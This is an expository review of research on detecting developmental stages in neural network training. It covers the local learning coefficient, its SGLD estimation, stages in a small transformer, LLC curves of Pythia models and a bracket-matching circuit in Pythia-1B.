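# Detecting developmental stages in larger language models, vision models and reinforcement-learning agents

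## What a developmental stage is and how it was first measured

In research on neural networks, a developmental stage is a stretch of training in which a model acquires one recognisable kind of structure or behaviour. A transition is the comparatively short change between one stage and the next. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this research in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which divided the training of a small language model into five stages. The practical interest is in models thousands of times larger. If those models also change through sharp, separate transitions, a developer could set an alarm that flags a point in training for inspection whenever a monitored number moves by more than a set amount. If a great many transitions overlap, the number may climb throughout training, and no single alarm could track the transitions.

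A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the input is a text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Researchers state it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

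Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves each one slightly in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, continues for thousands or millions of steps. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.

Training can be pictured as a descent through a landscape, where each place is a possible setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. Developers usually watch only the height, but two places at the same height can have very different surroundings. At one, any small change to the parameters raises the loss, while at the other, thousands of parameters can change without affecting it. A landscape measure is a number that captures such differences, based on how the loss changes when the parameters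 move slightly from their current values.

### Volume around a minimum

Most of the work on stages relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the loss landscape. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it from singular learning theory in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

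The definition starts from a local minimum, a place w₀ from which no small move lowers the loss. Draw a small ball around it, choose a tolerance ε, and ask what volume of the ball has a loss within ε of the minimum. Call this volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In some cases a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the right-hand side, without changing λ. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby settings remain almost as good as the best one even at strict tolerances.

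Two loss landscapes with two parameters each show the difference. In the first, the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so V is proportional to ε and λ = 1. In the second, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, and λ = 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the disc fills about 0.008% of the square in which both parameters run from −1 to 1. The low-loss settings in the second landscape form a cross along the axes that fills about 19% of the same square. If ε is made 10,000 times smaller, the disc's area shrinks 10,000-fold, while the cross's area shrinks only about tenfold.

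Where the parameters act separately, the LLC is a sum over directions. A direction in which the loss rises as the square adds 1/2, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one with no effect adds nothing. The LLC is therefore a sort of effective parameter count, divided by two. It does not measure steepness, though people often say it does. A loss of 100w₁² + 100w₂² makes a much narrower bowl than w₁² + w₂², yet both have λ = 1, because the two discs shrink at the same rate. In terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits needed in specifying the parameters to halve an error that is already small.

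### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute that volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise and a leash:

1. Start at the checkpoint's parameters w₀ and record the loss there.
2. Draw a small batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss, the direction of steepest increase.
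3. Take a small step against the gradient, add a pull back towards w₀, and add a random kick to every parameter.
4. Repeat this a few hundred or a few thousand times, recording the loss at each step.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w₀, and multiply by a constant.

As a formula, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w₀)

where n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. The idea behind it is simple enough. If the surroundings of w₀ contain many settings that are nearly as good, the random kicks do little harm and the average loss stays close to where it began. The constant makes the numbers agree with the definition. In a walk of this kind, each direction in which the loss rises as the square contributes on average 1/2 to the product, each direction in which it rises as the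 fourth power contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing, exactly as in the count above.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Hoogland and colleagues ran the walk at a higher temperature and used the batch size, 100, in place of n, which makes the constant 100/log 100, or 21.7. For their language model, one unit of estimated LLC therefore corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 0.05 nats during the walk. Because the estimates depend on such settings, comparing them between checkpoints of one run is safer than treating them as counts of anything.

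Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, note that computing the gradient on small batches removes the formal guarantee that the walk samples without bias, so the method has to be checked by experiment. They tested it on deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another and for which mathematicians have worked out the true coefficient. The estimates matched the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small network with nonlinear units, where no theoretical value exists, the small-batch method agreed with an older one that uses the full dataset at every step.

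These checks took place at true minima, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is not one. Its loss is still falling, so if the pull back to w₀ is too weak, the walk drifts toward lower loss and the estimate can come out negative. The estimate explodes if the step size is too large and doesn't settle if it is too small. Settings that work at the end of a run can fail near its beginning. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, though they regard why this works as an open problem.

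### Why the theory leads one to expect transitions

The theoretical case for transitions concerns a Bayesian learner. Such a learner never settles on one setting of the parameters. It holds a probability for every setting and revises all of these probabilities as examples come in. For a whole region of parameter space, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the weight that the region holds before one scales the weights to add up to one, so the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Watanabe's formula for the free energy around a minimum with loss L and LLC λ is, leaving out smaller terms,

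F ≈ nL + λ log n

The first term is the penalty for fitting the data badly, and the second is the penalty for complexity. n examples can distinguish two settings only if their losses differ by more than about 1/n. The settings around the minimum that the examples can't distinguish from it fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this volume is the second term, λ log n. More complex solutions have a larger penalty because fewer settings around them fit almost as well.

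Now let two solutions compete, a simple one and a complex one that fits better. The penalty for bad fit grows in proportion to n and the penalty for complexity only with its logarithm, so the complex solution must prevail in the end. It does so once

n / log n > (rise in λ) / (fall in L)

Suppose the complex solution has an LLC higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 10,000, which n/log n reaches when n is about 117,000. With 50,000 examples, the better fit lowers the complex solution's free energy by 500 and the added complexity raises it by 1,082, so the simple solution holds nearly all the probability. With 200,000 examples, the decrease is 2,000 and the increase is 1,221, so the complex solution holds nearly all the probability.

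The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. On these two terms alone, the odds are about 460 to 1 against the complex solution at 116,000 examples and about 190,000 to 1 in its favour at 118,000, an increase in data of less than 2%. In this sense, the theory predicts long periods in one kind of solution and short transitions to another with lower loss and a higher LLC.

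None of this is a theorem about gradient descent. A network in training has one setting of its parameters at a time and moves from it by small steps, so it cannot leap to a distant region when the balance of free energies tips. That something similar happens anyway is a conjecture. The evidence that Hoogland and colleagues could point to was a result by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. There, Bayesian learning and gradient descent both passed through rapid transitions, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at each. For larger models Hoogland and colleagues expected something less sharp, namely gradual changes with brief moments of stability in between.

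### Five stages in a transformer of 3 million parameters

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, but kept only its attention layers. The model had 3,355,016 parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head draws information from earlier positions. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of texts, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

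They estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training, smoothed the resulting curve, and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or a low point close enough to zero. The result depends on four choices: how far apart the checkpoints are, how much to smooth the curve, whether to measure time in steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement.

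In this method, the LLC changes during a stage and levels off at the boundary between stages. An alarm triggered by a large change would therefore go off in the middle of a stage, while one triggered by the curve leveling off would go off at the end.

The procedure gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
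| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second half of the induction circuit; learning from context |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

The right-hand column comes from separate measurements. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows another in the training data. The match was closest near step 900, only 0.3 nats short of the best possible score. For LM2, they zeroed the part of the model that encodes a token's position in the text. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, but raised it by growing amounts afterwards. The model also improved sharply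 on 1,000 common token sequences relative to ordinary text of the same length.

The two parts of an induction circuit formed in LM3 and LM4. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A came before token B once, the circuit raises the probability of B at the next A. A model with this circuit predicts the later syllables of the name Dursley much better the second time the name appears on a page. The circuit needs heads in the first layer that attend to the previous token and heads in the second layer, called induction heads, that find the earlier occurrence. In LM3, two first-layer heads began to attend strongly to the previous token. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to the earlier occurrence, and the model's loss at the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss at the 50th, a sign that it had started to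 use the longer context.

The stages are less cleanly divided than the table suggests. In LM2, the heads that would become induction heads were already starting to read from the internal channels that the first-layer heads write to, before any change appeared in the model's output or in where its heads attended. The previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM4, so this one circuit formed over three stages, even though the model has only sixteen heads.

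LM3 is also awkward for the free-energy argument. Loss and LLC both fell during this stage, and a solution that is both more accurate and simpler has lower free energy at every n, so an ideal Bayesian learner would already have reached it. Hoogland and colleagues face a related difficulty with a second model, a transformer of 51,717 parameters that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. In its third and fourth stages, the LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1 while many of its internal weights shrank to zero. They suggest that one of the many differences between Bayesian learning and gradient descent may be responsible, but they do not explain the fall in LM3.

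LM5 takes up 33,000 of the 50,000 training steps. The loss fell by 0.34 nats in that time, nearly as much as in LM4, so the model was still learning, but Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change to associate with this stage. They expect that only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, will affect the LLC enough to appear as distinct stages between plateaus. This is one reason later researchers compute the LLC for single components or kinds of data (refined LLCs), or measure how such numbers respond to small changes in the data (susceptibilities). Two thirds of this small model's training already lacks legible stages, which suggests that a single number will track a large model's development poorly.

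The additional runs mostly support the division. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model from five random seeds, each with different starting parameters and a different order of data. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs. LM5 split into further stages in three of them, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. The regression model went through the same five stages in all five of its runs. They also tried to detect the regression model's stages with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, but its usual summary statistics showed only one of the four boundaries.

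A one-layer language model is a less clear case. It finished learning bigrams and began to use position at step 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model. But this was its second boundary, because its LLC had also dropped between steps 400 and 900, for reasons nobody investigated. The same change in behaviour can therefore come at a different place in the sequence of boundaries when the architecture changes. The small vocabulary may also matter. Hoogland and colleagues think it helped make the plateau at the end of LM1 so prominent, since each pair of tokens becomes rarer as the vocabulary grows. Their tokenizer is a cut-down version of GPT-2's, which has ten times as many tokens.

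### Four tests for later cases

Claims to have found stages in larger models differ widely in strength, and four questions separate the strong from the weak.

1. Did the researchers find the boundaries before they knew what to look for? A measure that only confirms known changes is of little use for catching unknown ones. The boundary rule of Hoogland and colleagues contains no information about bigrams or attention heads, which counts in its favour. But they chose their architecture because others had already watched induction heads form in it, and they looked for matching changes with the boundaries in hand. Some metric or other will usually turn near any given step. Their failure to fill LM5 at least shows that the search could come up empty.

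2. Do the boundaries recur when someone repeats the training from another random seed? Otherwise they may be accidents of one run or of the noise in the estimator. Here the small transformer does well for its first four stages and badly for its last.

3. Do the boundaries match a change that someone has established by other means? LM3 and LM4 have the best claim, since Olsson and colleagues had described the induction circuit in 2022 without any use of the LLC. Even so, a match in time is a correlation, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link between landscape and structure remains to be shown.

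4. Could anyone have seen the boundaries while training was still running? In this case, no. The smoothing draws on the whole curve, and one cannot tell a pause from the end of all movement until the curve moves again. Cost is an obstacle too. Each estimate took 20 walks of 200 steps, so a dozen checkpoints used about as many gradient steps as the entire training run, and the full curve took around 200 GPU-hours for a model that trained in about 6. For the additional seeds they used fewer walks and brought the figure down to about 2 TPU-hours, against 1.5 for training. That is affordable for a model of this size, but still more than the training itself.

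## One complexity number for whole language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters

The transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues found five stages has about 3 million parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of language models up to 2,000 times larger, at checkpoints spread over much of their training. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the LLC kept rising across these checkpoints. They report no stages, but they were not looking for any; they were testing whether the LLC predicts how far a model can be compressed, partly because compression offers a check on LLC estimates, which nobody can verify directly for models this large.

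### The Pythia models and their checkpoints

Pythia is a family of language models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023 for research on how models change during training. All are transformers trained on the same data in the same order. The data come from the Pile, the text collection also used to train the small transformer. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens and the whole run covers about 300 billion.

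Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used all 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model. Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They dropped the later ones, which cover more than a third of training, because the original runs seemed to have become unstable.

The missing beginning matters more for detecting stages. The small transformer had passed through all four of its identifiable stages by step 17,000, after reading about 1.7 billion tokens, whereas a Pythia model has already read 4.2 billion by step 2,000. The comparison looks better in steps, since the small transformer was still in its second stage at step 2,000. It isn't clear which count carries over to larger models. If it is the token count, the stages we would most expect to see were over before the first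 measurement. Hoogland and colleagues also placed their stage boundaries on a logarithmic time scale, where the measured range, from step 2,000 to 90,000, covers only about a third of the distance from step 1 to 143,000.

### Why a low LLC should make a model compressible

The main form of compression in the study is quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. If many parameter settings near a checkpoint perform almost as well, a coarse grid of allowed values probably includes one of them. A checkpoint with few such settings nearby needs a finer grid.

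One can turn this into a formula by comparing volumes. Let the grid have spacing h in each of d dimensions, so that each cell has volume hᵈ. The settings within ε of the checkpoint's loss fill a volume of roughly ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Rounding should be safe as long as a cell is no bigger than this region, and the coarsest safe grid makes the two volumes equal:

hᵈ = ε^λ, and therefore bits per parameter = log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

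At a fixed tolerance, the number of bits needed should grow in proportion to the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues present this as an informal argument. It isn't a proof, because a region can have a large volume and still be too thin to hold a cell.

They do prove a related theorem. Suppose someone transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then sending the data in a code based on that model. One way of doing this produces a message longer than an ideal code by λ log n, plus smaller terms, where n is the number of examples. The complexity penalty in Watanabe's free energy is also λ log n. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent their true distribution exactly, so for language models it is more a motivation than a guarantee.

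The experiment itself goes as follows:

1. Take a checkpoint and measure its loss.
2. Choose a range from −m to m, move any parameter outside the range to its edge, and round every parameter to the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values. With n_q = 16, for example, there are 15 allowed values.
3. Search for the m that gives the lowest loss after rounding.
4. Find the smallest n_q for which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats. This is the critical n_q, and a higher value means a less compressible model.
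5. Compare the critical n_q with the estimated LLC, checkpoint by checkpoint.

A rise of 0.5 nats is considerable damage, since it divides the geometric average probability of the right token by about 1.65. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss begins to climb steeply around there. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

### How well the LLC predicted compression

The critical n_q rose linearly with the LLC over, in the paper's words, "a large fraction of training steps". The linear fits had an R² of about 0.98 or more, meaning that they accounted for about 98% or more of the variation. But they leave out some checkpoints, and the paper gives no rule for choosing which, so the R² describes only the stretch of training in which the relation was linear. The fits also differ slightly from the theory. The formula makes the number of bits linear in the LLC, whereas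 the fits as described are to n_q itself, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Over a narrow range, the two relations would look much the same.

Other kinds of compression gave a looser relation or none.

| Method | As the LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best range for each checkpoint | Checkpoints needed a finer grid; linear over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest parameter | Checkpoints needed a finer grid; straight lines fitted less well |
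| Replacing weight matrices in some layers with products of smaller ones | Checkpoints mostly withstood less compression; the 6.9-billion model leveled off late in training |
| Adding noise in proportion to each parameter | Checkpoints mostly tolerated less noise |
| Adding noise of the same size to every parameter | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too uneven to compare with the LLC |

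Equal-sized noise may have failed because parameters change in magnitude during training, and the same disturbance does less harm to large parameters than to small ones. These changes in scale should not affect the LLC. Furman and Lau tested this on small networks where multiplying one layer by a factor and dividing the next by it leaves every output unchanged. They varied the factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated LLC stayed the same as long as they adjusted the sampler's step sizes to match.

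A more serious problem is that time alone would explain most of the agreement, since the LLC and the critical n_q both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the curves look much the same when the critical n_q is plotted against the training step instead of the LLC. Any quantity that rises steadily through training would have passed this test to some degree. The evidence would be much stronger if the LLC paused or fell at some point and the critical n_q did the same.

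### What the LLC curves look like

Urdshals and colleagues plotted the LLC of nine models against the training step. They had to give the sampler a smaller step size for larger models and shorter walks for models with 1 billion parameters or more.

| Parameters | SGLD step size | Steps in each walk | LLC during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.001 | 200 | Not smooth; very large at step 90,000 |
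| 31 and 70 million | 0.0003 | 200 | Not smooth |
| 160 and 410 million | 0.0001 | 200 | Smooth rise |
| 1 and 1.4 billion | 0.00003 | 100 | Smooth rise |
| 2.8 billion | 0.00001 | 100 | Smooth rise |
| 6.9 billion | 0.000003 | 100 | Smooth rise |

The paper identifies no plateau or turning point in any of the six larger models, so their timing can't be compared across sizes. It doesn't interpret the irregularities in the three smaller models as stages or report whether they coincide. Even if they did, the cause could be the data, because every Pythia model trains on the same batch at the same step.

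The only jump they single out is the very large value for the smallest model at step 90,000, which they attribute to unstable training. An alarm based on the LLC would presumably have gone off at that step. A developer might find the warning useful, but it would be unrelated to the model acquiring a new kind of structure.

The smooth curves do not rule out separate stages. Many small, overlapping transitions would produce curves like these, and so would a few sharp transitions that all came before step 2,000. Nobody has applied the boundary rule of Hoogland and colleagues to these curves, and a curve can look smooth while its slope dips. Urdshals and colleagues designed the study to test compressibility, so the absence of reported stages is not evidence that there were none. Still, the largest published set of whole-model LLC curves gives no positive support for separate stages in large models.

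Relative to training, the estimates take much less computing here than for the small transformer, where a full curve took far more computing than the training did. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one H200, a high-end data-center GPU. It used four walks of 100 steps with 32 sequences per step, or 12,800 sequences, as many as the model reads in 12.5 steps of training. An estimate at every thousandth training step would therefore add only about 1% to the gradient computation, so the computing required would not rule out an alarm.

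But the estimate takes little compute because the walks are short, totaling 400 gradient steps. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, used 4,400 passes through the network per checkpoint and put the recommended range at 10,000 to 1,000,000. Furman and Lau advise continuing each walk until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that, since a walk that ends too early gives too low an LLC.

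### Why nobody knows the true values

To calculate an LLC exactly, mathematicians look for coordinates in which the loss near the minimum is a product of powers, as in the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴. Dividing 1 by each exponent gives 1/2 and 1/4, and the LLC is the smaller of these, 1/4. (If the change of coordinates stretches space, the fractions need a correction.) A theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a particular network is hard. When Furman and Lau wrote in 2024, nobody had done it for any deep network with nonlinear units. A language model's LLC also depends on the data as well as the network, and no formula describes the distribution of human text.

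Deep linear networks are the exception. The smallest one multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the right overall factor is 1, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The loss doesn't change along the curve formed by these pairs, so only one of the two directions counts and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. In 2024 Aoyagi published a formula for λ in linear networks of any depth. It uses only the widths of the layers and the rank of the overall map (the number of independent directions that remain after the multiplication).

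Furman and Lau checked the estimator against true values from this formula. They used several hundred random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. The largest class had 54 networks of up to 40 layers. The estimates matched the true values whether the walk started at a known minimum or gradient descent had to find one first. Some walks diverged, and Furman and Lau had to tune the sampler separately for each size class. In the largest class, each walk took 50,000 steps, and they used only the last tenth.

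Furman and Lau also tested the LLC estimator on a network that learns in stages. A deep linear network that starts from very small parameters learns its task in steps, each of which adds one to the rank of its overall map. As the loss fell at each step, the estimated LLC rose. To get around the problem that a checkpoint in mid-training isn't a minimum, they replaced the right answers in the data with the network's own current outputs, so that every checkpoint fit its relabelled data perfectly. The estimator can evidently follow separate transitions, although here the loss curve alone would have shown them.

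This is good evidence for the method, but the largest of these networks is about 70 times smaller than the 6.9-billion Pythia model and far simpler. Shirodkar and Narayanan, who propose a rival measure that takes less compute, first calibrated the sampler on a linear model with known LLCs between 9 and 25, and recovered them with 99% accuracy on average. They then estimated the LLC of small nonlinear transformers of four widths, trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. The estimates showed no trend with width, even with nine times as much sampling. They count this against the LLC, but the result is harder to interpret than the linear one because nobody knows the true values for these transformers, and if all four widths learned the same solution, their true LLCs might not differ.

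### How far the estimates depend on the sampler

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tests this on one trained model by changing only the sampler. (Grokking is the sudden improvement of some networks on new examples long after they have memorized their training data.) The estimated LLC varied systematically with how strongly the sampler was pulled back to its starting point, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same strength.

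A formula that Ji and colleagues give for an exactly quadratic loss shows why. Once the walk has settled, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

where γ is the strength of the pull and nβ is the constant that multiplies the rise in loss. In theory every such direction should count 1/2, however gentle its curvature. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these settings, a direction with curvature 10 counts 1/4, and one with curvature 0.1 counts only about 0.005. A great many directions that do affect the loss could drop out of the estimate in this way.

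The sampler can be tuned on models for which the correct answer is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) did this with deep linear networks and got better results than plain SGLD by giving each parameter its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients. Urdshals and colleagues also used this kind of adaptive sampler. However, settings that suit a linear network may not suit a transformer.

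The LLC estimates are on the order of hundreds, whether the model has millions of parameters or billions, and the paper lists these "unrealistic values" among the method's serious problems. For an LLC of 500 in the largest model, the compression formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter at a tolerance of 0.5 nats, while a grid with just two values takes one bit per parameter. The formula can't be expected to be exact, because it leaves out a constant and strictly holds only for very small tolerances. Still, the experiment can at best support a proportional relation between the LLC and compressibility, and can't confirm the size of the estimates.

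With these settings, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss, so an LLC of 100 means that the loss during the walk was on average 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's. That is almost seven times the increase allowed in the compression test, and nearly as much as the small transformer's loss fell in its first two stages combined. During such a walk, the model has therefore lost much of what it learned. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD moves Pythia-1B's parameters well outside the region in which the model's predictions are preserved.

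The curves still have some value. Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of one model, always with the same settings, and hypothesize that the distortions then affect every checkpoint alike. This hypothesis may be roughly right, but a walk that ranges so far from a checkpoint could easily miss a transition that changes only the checkpoint's close surroundings.

### Other open model families

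Pythia appears to be the only open model family so far with published LLC curves for whole models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied the same sampler to a larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model (one that scores another model's answers) built on Google's Gemma 2. The paper used the sampler to measure susceptibilities to changes in the data rather than to follow the LLC through training.

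Suitable checkpoints already exist. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion, and two 7-billion models from the LLM360 project. The two LLM360 models were trained on very different mixtures of text and code, so measuring their LLCs could show whether a turning point comes from the training data or from learning in general. The Pythia models cannot show this because they all saw their data in the same order.

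A different kind of measurement hints that whole-model curves in these families may have distinct features. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats training as lossy compression and finds phases of expansion and compression in OLMo-2 models and in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The two smaller SmolLM2 models show little compression. The paper suggests this is partly because their saved checkpoints begin comparatively late in training. The lack of early checkpoints is also the main gap in the Pythia curves.

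## A known circuit followed through the training of Pythia-1B

Compressibility was a weak check on the Pythia curves, because it falls through training while the LLC rises, and the two could match simply because both change over time. Ji and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They identified the parts of Pythia-1B that complete nested brackets and measured the loss landscape around every part of the model at all 154 checkpoints. If a landscape measure can track learning inside a large model, it should change when a part begins to matter more for the model's predictions. It did, but mostly because the measure and the part's importance both followed a trend across the whole model.

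### Matching brackets

In a correctly nested string such as ( [ ] ), each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm can track the open brackets with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its latest entry at each closing one. The latest entry determines which closing bracket is legal. Since the stack's contents are known exactly at every position, researchers can check whether a model holds the same information.

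The main experiments used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, in 128 strings of 128 tokens. Ji and colleagues scored the model only at the 5,475 positions where the next token was a closing bracket. At the end of its training on ordinary text and code, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct bracket at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were also legal at 89% of the scored positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the correct one ranked first 86.0% of the time. The model was better at choosing the type of closing bracket than at predicting that a closing bracket came next.

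### Twenty-six components in five steps

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. The MLP processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a shared vector of 2,048 numbers at each position, and components in later layers read from that vector.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without a landscape measure. They set each component's output to zero in turn (zero-ablation) and recorded the contrast, which is how much higher the model scores the correct closing bracket than a wrong one. They then started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until 80% of the contrast had returned. Through further experiments, they assigned roles to 26 components.

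| Step | Components | One test of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current bracket | MLP and all eight heads of layer 1 | Replacing the MLP with a lookup table preserved the contrast |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 2–6, three heads in layers 2 and 3 | Deleting the stack directions cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% |
| Retrieve the latest open bracket | Five heads in layers 8, 10 and 15 | Substituting another bracket type cut one head's attention to the open bracket by 65.5% |
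| Convert it to a closing bracket | MLP of layer 12 | Deleting its answer directions cost 8.4 percentage points |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 14–16 | Deleting any one's answer directions raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points |

The stack test is the most important. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in the shared vector that encode which brackets are open and in what order. They deleted these directions from the outputs of the eight components in the second step and tested the model on new strings. When they deleted 24 random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses this information to predict brackets, which is a stronger finding than being able to read the stack from its internal state, since networks often carry information they never use.

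It is less clear which heads belong to the circuit. The paper lists eleven heads that write evidence for the correct closing bracket, but seven of them are not among the 26.

The stack test also describes only the finished model. Earlier in training, the contrast depended partly on other components. On strings with two bracket types, removing one head in layer 8 lowered the contrast by 0.28 at step 1,000. By step 3,000 a second head in that layer had become important, and by step 32,000 removing either of them improved the contrast. A third head was still helping at the end. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the contrast fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the last checkpoint. Because the set of important components changed during training, it is harder to say when "the circuit" formed.

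### Four measurements for each component

For every component at every checkpoint, Ji and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions move when that component's parameters change slightly. They used the KL divergence, in nats, from the checkpoint's own predictions. It is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum of the divergence, as with Furman and Lau's relabelled data.

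They compared four quantities:

1. The Fisher trace is the total curvature over all the component's parameter directions, divided by two.
2. The count of constrained directions is the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss. Each direction adds nearly 1/2 once its curvature is well above a threshold.
3. The quartic correction measures how much faster or slower than a parabola the divergence rises.
4. The ablation effect is the KL divergence that results from setting the component's output to zero.

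The difference between the trace and the count is easiest to see in one direction with curvature μ. It adds μ/2 to the trace. To the count it adds the amount in the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, written here with a single setting s:

½ · sμ / (1 + sμ)

where s combines the inverse temperature with the permitted size of the parameter changes. In the main comparison s was 1,000,000, which puts the threshold at a curvature of one millionth.

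| Curvature μ | Added to the trace | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.000000005 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.495 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

Each row has 100 times the curvature of the row above, so it contributes 100 times as much to the trace. The count is sensitive mainly to changes in curvature near the threshold. It hardly changes when one stiff direction becomes 100 times stiffer, moving from the third row to the fourth. When a thousand nearly free directions move from the first row to the second, the count rises by about 245, but the trace rises only a tenth as much as it did for the one stiff direction.

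A single head has about 2.1 million parameters, so its curvature matrix has over 4 trillion entries. Ji and colleagues multiply this matrix by vectors using only gradient computations, so they never have to construct it. They estimate the distribution of curvatures from 32 multiplications at each of four random starts. The distribution gives the count at any temperature without a random walk.

In theory, the LLC's count of constrained directions should settle at a fixed value as s increases. In Pythia-1B it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s up to 1,000,000, and faster beyond that. The model's curvatures span many orders of magnitude with no gap between stiff and free directions, so the number of directions that count as constrained depends on the chosen threshold.

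The quartic correction was also tiny, making up about 0.03% of the LLC estimate at s = 10,000 wherever the parameter changes were small enough to preserve the model's predictions. Singular learning theory differs from older curvature methods partly in how it treats directions where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. At this scale, Ji and colleagues found that curvature alone accounted for almost all of the LLC estimate.

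### A trend shared by the whole model

To compare timing, Ji and colleagues calculated the change in each quantity between neighbouring checkpoints. They ranked the changes, removed the part that could be predicted from the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and correlated what was left. The result, a partial rank correlation, is 1 if two quantities always make their larger and smaller changes at the same times and 0 if they are unrelated.

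The median correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Pairing each component's trace with the median ablation curve of all 144 components gave a correlation of 0.50. A component's trace therefore matched its own ablation curve hardly better than it matched the median curve, so the 0.51 is weak evidence that the landscape follows the mechanism.

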